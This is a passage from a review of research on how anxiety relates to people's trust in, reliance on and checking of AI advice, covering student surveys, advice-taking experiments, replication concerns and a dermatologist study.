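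These studies agree on a pattern, but none of them shows what causes what. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness*, surveyed 563 Chinese undergraduates. They modelled trust as changing how much knowledge reduces anxiety, whereas Hu modelled anxiety as changing how much knowledge increases trust. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Double-Edged Algorithm Attitude*, treated anxiety as a result of students' attitudes. The 409 Chinese students in their study were more anxious about learning AI if they disliked algorithms and, to a lesser extent, if they admired them.

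The researchers assumed these orders, as Wu and colleagues did. Hu checked another part of the model by reversing the order of trust and academic confidence. The reversed version fitted almost as well (0.984 against 0.987 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit), and Hu calls the comparison weak evidence for the original order.

Estimates of how closely anxiety and trust are related also vary. Hu found a correlation of −0.20, while Li and colleagues found −0.57 among humanities and social science students and −0.60 among natural science students. Hu measured anxiety with eight statements about discomfort when interacting with AI, whereas Li and colleagues used Wang and Wang's broader scale. The different questionnaires may explain some of the gap, but a gap this large between two samples of Chinese students is a reason not to rely on either number.

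### Anxious people who are keener on AI

Some studies found the reverse of the usual relation. Wang and colleagues surveyed medical chatbot users and found that more anxious users trusted the chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33), were more attached to them (0.40) and had a stronger intention to keep using them (0.28). *The psychological mechanism and heterogeneity of art design students' intention* found that more anxious students also had a stronger intention to use AI. *Acceptance of AI-assisted English language learning tools in higher education* found that more anxious university students rated AI tools for learning English as more useful and were more satisfied with them, though its authors warn that this does not make anxiety beneficial.

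Anxiety could produce this pattern without making anyone keener, by putting off people who have little reason to use AI. For example, two people might both be nervous about medical chatbots. One has a persistent pain and can't see a doctor for three weeks, so she uses the chatbot anyway. The other is healthy and never opens it. A survey of users would include only the first. Calm people don't need such a strong reason to start, so the calm users include many who are only mildly interested. The anxious users will then look keener on average, even though anxiety has reduced the number of people who use the chatbot.

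Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents, which can have a similar effect by creating positive correlations between unrelated things. Researchers often check for this by calculating how much of the variation in all the answers a single factor could explain, and they usually accept anything under 50 percent. The figure was 32 percent in Hu's study and 48 percent, just under the limit, in the study by Wang and colleagues. The test is crude, but these figures are a reason to be more suspicious of the positive correlations among medical chatbot users than of Hu's results.

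Fear might also lead people to use AI. Dolan's *NoAIphobia* (2026) describes an article in *Telematics and Informatics* for which Kim, Lee and Lim surveyed 393 US college students who had used generative AI for coursework that semester. About half were graduate students, and the average age was 29. The students rated statements about why they used AI, how dependent on it they were, how they would feel without it and what they thought others would make of their using it.

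The strongest predictor of students' dependence on AI was competitive conformity, which means doing what classmates do so as not to fall behind them. Wanting to save time was a weaker predictor, and wanting to produce better work was weaker still. Students who depended more on AI reported more "noAIphobia", or nervousness at the thought of working without it. They also worried more that others would see them as lazy or as cheats, especially if they cared a lot about academic integrity.

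Students who were more nervous about being without AI intended more strongly to keep using it, while those who were more afraid of being judged intended to use it less. Lee and Kim (2025), in the abstract to their *Dataset for AI dependence model*, describe these two fears as opposing routes from dependence to continued use.

The survey is good evidence that both fears exist in the same group of students, but weaker evidence that fear makes students dependent. As Lee told Dolan, a single survey cannot establish the direction of cause. Students may rely on AI because they are afraid of falling behind, or they may say everyone else uses it to make their own dependence easier to defend. Competitive conformity also partly describes behaviour. A student who copies her classmates' use of AI will probably use it a lot, whether or not she is afraid.

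*Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression* (Petrova, 2026) describes a related study in which people who feared missing out on AI had more anxiety and depression, and a practical understanding of AI tools appeared to protect them. Kai and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that people who feared losing their jobs to AI had a weaker intention to adopt generative AI, while those who feared its effects on society had a stronger one. Some people who expect AI to replace them may see little point in learning to use it.

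What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. *Between support and substitution*, a study of students in China majoring in Spanish, distinguished between using AI to support one's work and using it to replace that work. Students who used AI as a substitute were more anxious about their studies (a correlation of 0.320) and their careers (0.194). For using AI as an aid in class, the correlations were close to zero. The anxiety in this study was not about AI, so the students had no particular reason to avoid it. Students who are afraid of failing may have a chatbot write their essays, or they may become afraid of failing because relying on a chatbot has left their Spanish poor.

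### Using AI to relieve distress

People can also turn to a chatbot because they feel bad. Researchers call AI use problematic when a person has trouble controlling it and it interferes with the rest of their life. Problematic use differs from over-reliance, since someone could talk to a chatbot compulsively and still doubt everything it told them. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies by Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, reports that compulsive use is associated with social anxiety, loneliness and a wish to escape, but that researchers lack common definitions and measures.

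Part of the link between anxiety and problematic use comes from how problematic use is measured. On the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety counts as a sign of problematic use. An anxious person who does this will score higher than a calm person who uses ChatGPT for just as long and finds it just as hard to stop.

Studies that follow people over time are rare. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 US adults twice. In August 2024 they reported why they used AI: to escape stress or problems, for company, for entertainment, or to learn and get things done. In August 2025 they answered questions about problematic use, based on the ChatGPT scale. People who had reported any wish to escape scored about half a point higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had reported none.

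All four motives, including the wish to escape, predicted problematic use. Their coefficients ranged from 0.201 for learning and getting things done to 0.328 for companionship, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. Using AI in 2025 to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 52 percent of the link between the wish to escape and problematic use, while how often people used AI accounted for 17 percent.

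One weakness of that comparison is that participants reported their emotional use and their problematic use in the same survey. The two also overlap, because using AI "to manage my feelings" is close to using it to relieve anxiety. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had the problem when they reported their motives. Serious problems were uncommon, with only seven of the 114 participants scoring above the midpoint of the scale. People with a mental health condition, who may be the most likely to seek relief from a chatbot, were more likely to drop out before the follow-up.

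Unlike most research on the subject, this study began with an experiment. In 2024, researchers assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, often about stress or personal struggles, while the others used AI as they normally would. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in dependence, problematic use or attitudes towards AI. This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of emotional conversation are enough to make people dependent on AI or change how they feel about it. But the groups had only 69 and 45 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

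### A U-shaped relation between use and anxiety

If anxiety leads some people to avoid AI and others to use it heavily, the most anxious people should be among both the lightest and the heaviest users. Frenkenberg and Hochman (2025) report this pattern in *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It*. In October 2024 they surveyed 242 adults from several countries, aged 18 to 73, through the online research platform Prolific. They measured AI anxiety with Wang and Wang's scale and used other questionnaires to measure dependency, motives for using AI and two general kinds of anxiety.

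Frenkenberg and Hochman found that anxiety was lowest among moderate users and higher among both light and heavy users. They suggest that people become less afraid as they get to know AI, but that heavy users start to worry about dependence and loss of control. It is just as plausible that anxiety about falling behind leads people to use AI heavily. People unfamiliar with AI tools skipped the questionnaires, so the light users did not include people who refuse to use AI.

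To test for a U, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

anxiety = constant + b₁ × use + b₂ × use²

If anxiety follows a U-shaped curve as AI use increases, the linear coefficient (b₁) should be negative and the quadratic coefficient (b₂) positive. Frenkenberg and Hochman found both signs, with b₁ at −0.69 (standard error 0.29, p = 0.047) and b₂ at 0.94 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.007). The curve explained 8.6 percent of the variation in anxiety, so how much people used AI did not explain most of the differences in their anxiety.

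These numbers cannot all be right. Dividing b₂ by its standard error gives 23.5, which would make the p-value far smaller than 0.007. The curve's lowest point, −b₁ ÷ (2 × b₂), would be at a use score of 0.37. The average score was 4.42 with a standard deviation of 0.93, so that point would be more than four standard deviations below the average, and anxiety would rise with use for practically everyone in the study. The article may contain a misprint, or it may mix coefficients and standard errors in different units. Until someone reanalyses the data, the U-shape is only an interesting possibility.

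A second curve in the same article is another reason for caution. Frenkenberg and Hochman found the opposite shape for annihilation anxiety, a fear of losing one's identity or sense of self, with the most anxiety among moderate users. They had predicted a straight line and tested for a curve after finding no linear relationship. Researchers who do this will sometimes find a pattern by chance, and this result was only just significant (p = 0.050) and explained 2.6 percent of the variation.

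### Fear of AI and fear of being without it

In Frenkenberg and Hochman's study, people who used AI more tended to be more dependent on it (a simple correlation of 0.27), but more dependent people were no more anxious about AI (−0.02). The dependency scale includes the statement "I feel unprotected without AI tools", so it partly measures unease at being without AI. In this sample, that unease seems to have been unrelated to fear of AI itself.

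People who were more anxious about AI had weaker motives for using it, such as enjoyment or expected benefits (a correlation of −0.40), while people who were more dependent on it had stronger ones (0.55). All of this comes from one questionnaire, but a general habit of agreeing with statements would push both correlations in the same direction, so it cannot explain their opposite signs.

The two fears can occur together. Among the Chinese students Wu and colleagues surveyed, those who were more anxious about AI also tended to depend on it more, although the anxiety and dependence questionnaires overlap, which may exaggerate the connection. Students may be more likely than other adults to have both fears because they compete with classmates who use AI and are often unsure whether their teachers allow it.

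Among people who fear both using AI and being without it, anxiety could easily show no overall relation to use. An office worker might dread opening the AI chat window and also dread falling behind colleagues who answer their email twice as fast. As long as her employer requires her to use the software, her behaviour won't show which fear is stronger. If the employer made it optional, a worker who mainly feared AI would probably stop using it, while one who mainly feared being without it would carry on. Researchers could test this by measuring both fears, then making an AI tool optional for a randomly chosen half of a workforce.

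## How anxiety from other causes affects advice-taking

Experiments on incidental anxiety avoid the main weakness of the surveys, because researchers decide at random who is made anxious.

The main argument that anxiety makes people trust advice too much comes from the best-known experiments on anxiety and advice-taking. In those experiments, however, the anxiety had nothing to do with AI, and the advice supposedly came from people.

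### From anxiety to following bad advice

In *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) argue that anxious people feel uncertain and not in control, whatever caused their anxiety, and that this lowers their confidence in their own judgment. Anxious people therefore ask for advice more often and give it more weight. They also become worse at telling good advice from bad, because people who doubt their own estimates find a wider range of other estimates believable.

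Suppose a calm person and an anxious person each guess that a jar holds $20 in coins. The calm person is sure his guess is within $3, so a suggestion of $28 seems absurd to him. The anxious person thinks she could be off by $10, so $28 seems possible to her and she moves her guess towards it.

The paper reports eight experiments, which *Worry at Work*, Brooks's 2013 dissertation, reprints in full. Most participants were students. Where a cell in the table has two numbers, they refer to good and bad advice, or to a good and a bad adviser. Weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice.

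| Experiment | People | Source of anxiety | Measure | Anxious group | Neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | Film | Asked for advice | 90% | 72% |
| 1 | (83 who asked) | Film | Weight of advice | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 127 | Film | Weight of advice | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 79 | Music | Followed the advice | 68% | 41% |
| 4 | 122 | Writing | Weight of advice | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 5a | 103 | Writing | Rated quality of advice (1 to 7) | 5.56 and 5.29 | 5.44 and 3.86 |
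| 5b | 189 | Writing | Weight of advice | Similar for both | Lower for bad advice |
| 5c | 118 | Writing | Weight of advice | 0.56 and 0.60 | 0.34 and 0.11 |
| 6 | 139 | Writing | Weight of advice | 0.58 and 0.61 | 0.34 and 0.15 |

In experiment 1, participants guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs. They then watched either a mountaineering accident from the film *Vertical Limit* or a documentary about fish, and guessed again, with advice if they wanted it. Experiment 2 added a group who watched a clip that made them angry. Anger is also unpleasant, but angry people feel sure of themselves. The angry participants gave the advice less weight (0.21) than the neutral group did, so feeling bad in general doesn't explain the effect of anxiety.

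In experiment 3, participants heard either the theme from *Psycho* or a piece by Handel and had three minutes to solve a maths problem that nobody in a pilot study had solved in that time. A handwritten note told them which of five answers to choose. In the later experiments, participants wrote about either a time they had felt very anxious or how they usually spent their evenings, and most of them then estimated how much money was in jars of coins.

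Experiment 4 tested whether anxious people follow advice because they can't think clearly. Anxious participants thought more slowly, taking longer to type the colour of a word such as "red" when it appeared in yellow. But their self-confidence predicted how far they followed the advice, while how much they slowed down did not.

These effects are large, ranging from about 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations for weight of advice. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average anxious participant gave the advice more weight than 73 to 86 percent of the neutral group did.

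Anxious participants were less self-confident in all seven experiments that measured self-confidence. In experiment 1, their average was 4.87, compared with 6.21 in the neutral group. (The dissertation prints a higher average for the anxious group in experiment 3, but its text and regression table both indicate lower confidence in that group, so the two averages are probably swapped.) When the researchers accounted for self-confidence in experiment 2, the standardised effect of anxiety on advice-taking fell from 0.29 to 0.10.

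That would be expected if anxious people took advice because they had lost confidence. But the researchers induced anxiety and only measured confidence. To show that confidence itself changes advice-taking, they would have had to raise or lower it directly.

The evidence that anxious people are worse at telling good advice from bad is less solid. The claim holds only if the gap between responses to good and bad advice differs reliably between the anxious and neutral groups. It did in experiment 5a, where participants only rated the advice, and in 5c. In experiments 5b and 6, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08 and p < 0.07).

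In Experiment 5c, the researchers told some participants that their adviser had come within 25 cents of the true amount 80 percent of the time, and told others 50 percent. Even 50 percent is very accurate, since the spread of guesses in the pilot study suggests that only about one person in 25 would come that close to the value of a jar. Yet the neutral group gave the 50 percent adviser a weight of just 0.11, while the anxious group gave it 0.60. Anxious participants ignored the difference between the two advisers, but given what they had been told, they responded more sensibly to the weaker adviser than the neutral group did.

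People tend to give advice too little weight. Someone who thinks an adviser knows as much as she does should move about halfway towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. In experiments 1, 2 and 4, the anxious groups came closer to this than the neutral groups. Anxiety could therefore reduce under-reliance on good advice and increase over-reliance on bad advice. In *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, Gino and Schweitzer (2008) similarly found that gratitude made people more receptive to advice and more accurate.

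### Whether the experiments can be relied on

Brooks and Schweitzer both say they lack the data needed to reproduce the results of any of these eight experiments. Their answers appear on Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of the data in papers that Francesca Gino co-wrote. Both say that Gino was involved in collecting the data for experiments 1, 2, 3, 5b and 6, and both answer "don't know" for 4, 5a and 5c.

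Schweitzer says he never had the raw data for any experiment. Brooks says she once had the data for Experiment 5c but no longer does. The organisers of the Many Co-Authors site invited all 143 of Gino's co-authors to take part, and the site publishes their answers without vetting them.

The site exists because of findings about Gino's other work. Uri, Joe and Leif, who write the blog Data Colada, presented evidence in 2023 of data tampering in four papers she co-wrote. Harvard, where she was a professor, investigated her work and concluded that she had committed research misconduct. Journals have retracted all four papers. Gino disputes the accusations. In *Reactions to the Many Co-Authors Project* (2023), on her website Francesca v. Harvard, she writes of "the pain of being wrongly accused".

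The 2012 paper on anxiety and advice is not one of the four, and there appears to be no finding against it. The same three researchers published a different paper on anxiety with others in 2016. One of that paper's co-authors reports on Many Co-Authors that the team is retracting it after an audit found unexplained problems in two of its datasets. The audit did not cover the 2012 experiments.

The 2012 results may be correct, but they are best treated as a hypothesis that needs support from data other people have collected.

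In a Chinese study, *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* (Zhang, Du and Wang, 2015), 127 students watched film clips and then estimated the number of coins in a glass. Anxious students gave advice more weight than students in a neutral state. In a second experiment with 120 students, the researchers found no difference between those with very high and very low trait anxiety. Comparing the extremes should make a difference easier to detect, so the result suggests that being an anxious person matters less than feeling anxious at the time.

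Napora's undergraduate project, *Man, Machine, or Something in Between?*, induced anxiety in people before they received human or AI advice about jars of coins. It found that emotion made little difference. Napora suggests that the emotions may have needed a stronger trigger, but the presentation gives no sample size or statistics.

Evidence is also mixed for the theory behind the contrast between anxiety and anger. The theory holds that each emotion carries over into unrelated judgments, so that fear makes people feel uncertain while anger makes them feel sure. Lerner and Keltner reported in 2001 that how prone people were to fear and anger was related to how they judged risks. Lu, Efendić and Feldman repeated the study as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the plan before the results are known.

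In *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, Chambers (2024), who oversaw the review of the replication, describes the evidence as mixed. One reviewer called the replication partially successful. The replication examined how fearful people generally are and how they judge risk, so it bears more on the theory than on whether a frightening film makes people follow advice.

Evidence independent of Gino's work also links confidence to advice-taking. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their judgment. Differences in mood did not explain the result. In the fourth study, the more powerful participants were also less accurate, so high confidence can lead people to ignore advice they need.

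Students guessing at coins also have little at stake. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) examines a game show, where contestants make decisions in public and for real stakes. Their estimates did not improve much after they took advice, and averaging their own estimates with the advice would have helped very little. The paper concludes that tightly controlled laboratory studies may misrepresent how people take advice in such settings.

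### Self-confidence and advice from AI

Whether anxiety makes people rely more on AI depends partly on why anxious people take more advice. If the reason is that they doubt their own judgment, a machine's advice may serve them as well as a person's. But Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer also suggest that anxious people want more contact with others, which an AI adviser may not provide.

In the Chinese coin experiment, Zhang, Du and Wang expected anxious people to look for emotional support, which a kind adviser could provide, as well as information. Students followed kinder advisers more, but the researchers detected no extra effect of kindness among the anxious ones. This fits the idea that anxious people take advice out of self-doubt somewhat better than the idea that they want company.

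Recent experiments with AI confirm that less confident people ask for more help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 US adults planned four events, such as a camping trip. Before each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in AI. They could then call up a plan that ChatGPT had written.

The odds that a participant asked for ChatGPT's plan fell by 81 percent for each standard deviation of extra self-confidence and rose about fivefold for each standard deviation of extra confidence in AI. Self-confidence mattered much less once participants had seen the plan. Someone one standard deviation less self-confident wrote a plan only 0.03 closer to ChatGPT's, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

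The study also offers a rough test of whether less confident people are worse at noticing flaws in advice. The researchers had removed an important step from each ChatGPT plan. Participants who asked for advice included that step in 15 percent of their own plans, compared with 30 percent for those who declined. Self-confidence had no detectable effect on whether they included it, but so few people did that the test could easily have missed an effect.

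In a second study of 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who saw ChatGPT's plan. Seeing it increased people's confidence both in AI and in themselves. AI advice might therefore restore some of the confidence that anxiety takes away. But an anxious person wouldn't necessarily become more independent, because her confidence in the AI would also rise.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 percent. For example, a participant with an even chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have about a 37 percent chance at 4. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, but the estimate is fairly precise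 (95 percent confidence interval 25 to 55 percent).

Switching when unsure was often sensible in this experiment. Participants got 37 percent of the puzzles right on their own, and the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. After seeing its answers, they got only 50 percent right, so they would have done better to follow it more often. People may also have felt less confident on puzzles that really were harder for them.

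Incidental anxiety lowers people's confidence without giving them any new reason to doubt their answers. A frightened person might be as good at a puzzle as she was before and still give up a correct answer because a machine disagrees. Neither Colombatto and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues induced anxiety, so their results support the link between low confidence and reliance on AI, but not the one between anxiety and low confidence.

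### Anxiety about relationships

Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to worry about being rejected or abandoned by loved ones. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, tested whether it affects advice-taking. In their first experiment, 196 people in China guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice from either a human or an AI, and guessed again. People with more attachment anxiety relied more on AI advice, but reliance on human advice did not vary significantly with attachment anxiety.

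In a second experiment, 248 people were randomly assigned a priming task to bring on a secure, anxious or avoidant state of mind, and the results showed the same pattern. Shu and colleagues suggest that AI appeals to people with attachment anxiety because it seems objective and can't reject them, and warn that these people may adopt its wrong suggestions.

Low self-confidence alone doesn't explain this result, because it should have led people with attachment anxiety to follow human advisers more as well. Something about the AI must have mattered too, perhaps that asking it a foolish question disappoints nobody. For the same reason, an office worker who fears looking incompetent might take her questions to a chatbot instead of her manager.

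Attachment anxiety doesn't seem to make people trust AI more. *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* (Wu, Liew and Dorahy, 2025) surveyed 239 US adults who had never used AI for counselling. Participants read a short article about it, then rated how much they trusted it and how likely they were to try it. Attachment anxiety was unrelated to trust (a correlation of −0.02). It was weakly linked to a greater intention to try AI counselling, but only after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and a tendency to avoid closeness.

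The same article describes an earlier study in which Gillath and colleagues examined AI in general, including self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. People with more attachment anxiety trusted AI less, and trust fell when the researchers heightened that anxiety.

These findings could fit with those of Shu and colleagues, since a person may think less of AI than other people do and still follow its advice more if she thinks even less of her own judgment. But the studies also differ in country, type of AI and what was at stake, which ranged from guessing a stranger's weight to telling a chatbot about one's marriage.

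### Pressure to perform

Anxiety at work often comes from the task itself, because a mistake would have serious consequences. Haduong and Smith examined this kind of pressure in an earlier experiment, reported in *Raising the Stakes* (2024). Eighty-five online workers did the same hotel-review task as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, again with an AI that was wrong half the time. Some expected a fixed payment. Others believed that each mistake would lose them $0.80 of a $2 bonus on high-stakes reviews or $0.10 of a $1 bonus on low-stakes ones.

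Workers under high stakes were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, and about as good at resisting its wrong answers. Workers under low stakes were worse at resisting wrong answers. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improves the use of AI advice. If pressure works through anxiety, this is the opposite of what Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer would predict.

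The experiment is weak evidence for either view. The improvement under high stakes had an effect size of 0.023 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means everyone in one group outscored everyone in the other. With only 85 people, a difference that small would not normally be statistically significant, so the analysis probably treated each person's many decisions as independent.

Final accuracy was 48 or 49 percent whatever the stakes, which is no better than guessing. In a second experiment with 76 people, where highlighted words explained the AI's advice, the benefit of high stakes was no longer significant. The researchers did not measure anxiety, so losing 80 cents may have made people more careful without making them nervous.

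### Anxiety about AI itself

None of these experiments made people anxious about AI and then measured how much they relied on it. The results may not apply to anxiety about AI, which can change people's confidence in the adviser as well as in themselves.

The figures from Colombatto and colleagues give a sense of how much this could matter. In their study, confidence in oneself and confidence in AI had almost equal and opposite relations to asking for advice. The table below takes someone who is as likely to ask as not, and calculates how her chance of asking would change if different anxieties shifted each kind of confidence by half a standard deviation. (The shifts are invented.)

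| What she is anxious about | Confidence in herself | Confidence in AI | Chance of asking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated, such as a near-accident on the way to work | Lower | Same | 70% |
| AI giving wrong answers | Same | Lower | 31% |
| AI being cleverer than she is | Lower | Higher | 84% |
| Not understanding AI, and AI being unreliable | Lower | Lower | 50% |

These percentages are based on correlations, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. They also cover only whether someone asks for advice, and self-confidence was much less related to how closely people followed it. An experiment on AI anxiety would still need to measure both kinds of confidence, because opposite effects could otherwise cancel out unnoticed.

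## Who checks AI answers, and what anxiety changes

In most experiments on advice-taking, people have only their own judgment to test the advice against. Outside the laboratory, someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can usually look it up. Anxiety could make people check more often, because they fear a mistake. It could also make them check less often, because they want as little to do with the chatbot as possible or doubt they would spot an error.

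Very few studies have measured both anxiety and checking in the same people. Zhang and An's *Predictors of High School Students' Intentions and Behaviors* did so in a survey of 513 students aged 15 to 17 at three high schools in Hangzhou, China, that had already introduced AI tools.

### Anxious students say they check less

The students rated statements about asking AI for help, evaluating its answers (such as "I compare and verify AI-generated answers against my own understanding") and applying them to their work. Zhang and An estimated how AI anxiety was related to each behaviour among students with the same intention to use AI and the same confidence in their ability to use it. When they estimated how anxiety was related to intention, they adjusted for confidence, attitudes to AI and what students thought other people expected of them.

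| What students reported | Simple correlation with AI anxiety | Coefficient after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to use AI | −0.19 | 0.056 (not significant) |
| Asking AI for help | −0.30 | −0.112 |
| Evaluating its answers | −0.30 | −0.131 |
| Applying its answers | −0.36 | −0.247 |

Anxious students intended to use AI somewhat less, but the difference disappeared after the adjustment. If anxiety had made AI seem less useful or less enjoyable, the adjustment would hide that part of its effect. Anxiety was most strongly linked to whether students applied AI's answers. Zhang and An did not record whether those answers were right, so anxious students may have been rejecting correct answers, wrong answers or both.

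The result for evaluating is hard to interpret because students who ask AI for less have less to evaluate. Suppose a calm student gets 20 answers a week from a chatbot and checks 10 of them, while an anxious student gets 8 and checks 6. The anxious student checks fewer answers but a larger share of them, 75 percent compared with 50 percent. She might still give a lower rating to a statement about comparing and verifying answers, because she seldom does either.

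To distinguish less checking from less use, researchers would need to know what share of their AI answers each student checked. A cruder method is to compare students who ask AI for help equally often. Based on the correlations Zhang and An published, this would shrink the link between anxiety and evaluating from −0.30 to about −0.19. Comparing students who are also equally confident would shrink it to about −0.14.

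Less use therefore seems to explain only part of the link. The remaining link is small, at about 2 percent of the variation in evaluating, and it depends on students' ratings of how much they ask, not a count of their questions.

The survey also measured only unease about having to use AI, not fear that its answers are wrong, because Zhang and An took their five anxiety statements from the learning part of Wang and Wang's scale.

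Students who fear wrong answers describe checking AI output often. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, students used AI for graded coursework that they had to present to classmates and instructors. They were anxious about errors, and one described constantly second-guessing what the AI produced. Nursing students in *A Meta-synthesis of nursing students’ experiences with generative artificial intelligence-assisted learning* complained that they always had to verify ChatGPT's information.

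These are interviews, so we can't tell from them whether the most anxious students checked the most. Even without the anxiety, the biochemistry students might have checked just as carefully because of the grade. Some nursing students felt uneasy because they could never be sure of the content, so the need to check may cause anxiety as well as result from it.

### Some people always check and others never do

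Most people who use chatbots say they check at least some of the answers. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users, mostly computing and engineering students, and 67 percent agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. In *Perceptions and attitudes of medical students toward AI in anatomy learning*, 34 percent of students said they don't usually verify what AI tells them.

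The anatomy students' most common way of checking answers, used by 42 percent, was to ask the AI to base its answer on reliable sources. This may improve the answer, but it doesn't verify it, because the student still relies on the AI to report what the sources contain. Forty percent compared the answer with a textbook or atlas, and 13 percent asked a teacher.

People also say their checking depends on the situation. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 39 percent said they double-checked AI answers on high-stakes subjects. On average, participants neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when an answer seems obviously false.

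Results differ when researchers record what people do. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded which web pages 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a Google search. People could also use any other website or chatbot.

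Of the 199 people, 82 visited at least one non-AI website for every question and 63 never visited one. Only 54 did so for some questions but not others, although 115 described themselves as people who check under certain conditions. People were more likely to visit a non-AI website if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference.

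Trust in chatbots mattered much more. For otherwise similar people, each standard deviation of extra trust reduced the odds of visiting an ordinary website by about 93 percent. Yet the tendency to check varied so much from person to person that trust accounts for only about a fifth of that variation, judging by the coefficients Yazan and colleagues report. Anxiety may explain some of the rest, but they did not measure it.

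Yazan and colleagues interpret trust as something people brought to the experiment, but they measured it at the end. By then, people who looked things up had more chances to catch the chatbot making mistakes. Checking may therefore have lowered their trust, even if low trust also led them to check.

The experiment probably also understates how many people never check. Most people who started it dropped out when they learned they had to install a browser extension that tracked them. The researchers removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes.

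Other studies disagree about whether trust reduces checking. Pyae found almost no correlation between the two (0.01). But five participants had given the same rating to every statement, and without them the correlation was −0.12 (95 percent confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04). A result that changes this much when five people are left out isn't strong evidence that trust and checking are unrelated.

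In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the evidence behind the verdict with one click, without leaving the page. People who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the evidence, while those who trusted it more tended to rely on its explanations. This fits with what Yazan and colleagues found.

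In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, by contrast, people who trusted AI answers in search clicked through to the sources more often. But search users can skip an AI answer they distrust, whereas everyone in the experiments had to deal with the AI's answer. Distrust may lead people to check mainly when they can't avoid the AI.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the number of ordinary websites people visited was unrelated to whether they got the question right. The researchers deliberately chose wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm the chatbot's mistake. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they did this most, so something else about them may explain their better results.

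### Trust and caution when judging medical advice

An expert can sometimes recognise wrong advice without looking anything up. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists on 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated how likely each lesion was to be malignant, saw an AI's rating and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80 percent accurate and had it give wrong ratings for five images.

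Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct a wrong answer when its advice was right, but also more likely to give up a right answer when its advice was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, they had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. They followed the AI's advice more but were no better at judging whether it was right.

These links were modest, with trust explaining about 6 percent of the variation in relative AI reliance and 4 percent in relative self-reliance. (Küper and colleagues report 24 and 21 percent, but they appear to have printed the correlations, 0.24 and 0.21, without squaring them. The smaller figures match their test statistics.) The researchers measured trust after the task, so some doctors may have trusted the AI because they had found its advice convincing.

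Overall, the dermatologists relied on the AI too little. They followed correct advice in only 10 percent of the cases where it could have corrected them, and resisted wrong advice in 86 percent of the cases where it could have misled them. Their accuracy rose from 63.9 to 64.9 percent, while the AI alone was right 79 percent of the time. The scoring slightly overstates their resistance, because ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong. A doctor who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion had been influenced a lot by the AI but was still marked wrong.

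If anxiety lowers trust, an anxious dermatologist would resist wrong advice slightly better but also reject more correct advice. In this experiment, lower trust would probably have done more harm than good, because the AI could have corrected a doctor in 1,384 cases and misled one in only 569.

However, the effect would be small. Surveys of Chinese students found correlations between anxiety and trust from −0.20 to −0.60. Multiplying these by 0.24, the correlation between trust and relative AI reliance, gives −0.05 to −0.14. Dermatologists may differ from Chinese students, and anxiety may also affect advice-taking in ways that don't involve trust.

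People can also be more cautious about AI's advice without rejecting it more often. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 46 people who had no medical role. Participants saw X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken, and had to agree or disagree quickly. The researchers told them the advice came either from an AI or from humans (other participants in one experiment and trained radiologists in the other), but did not check whether they believed this.

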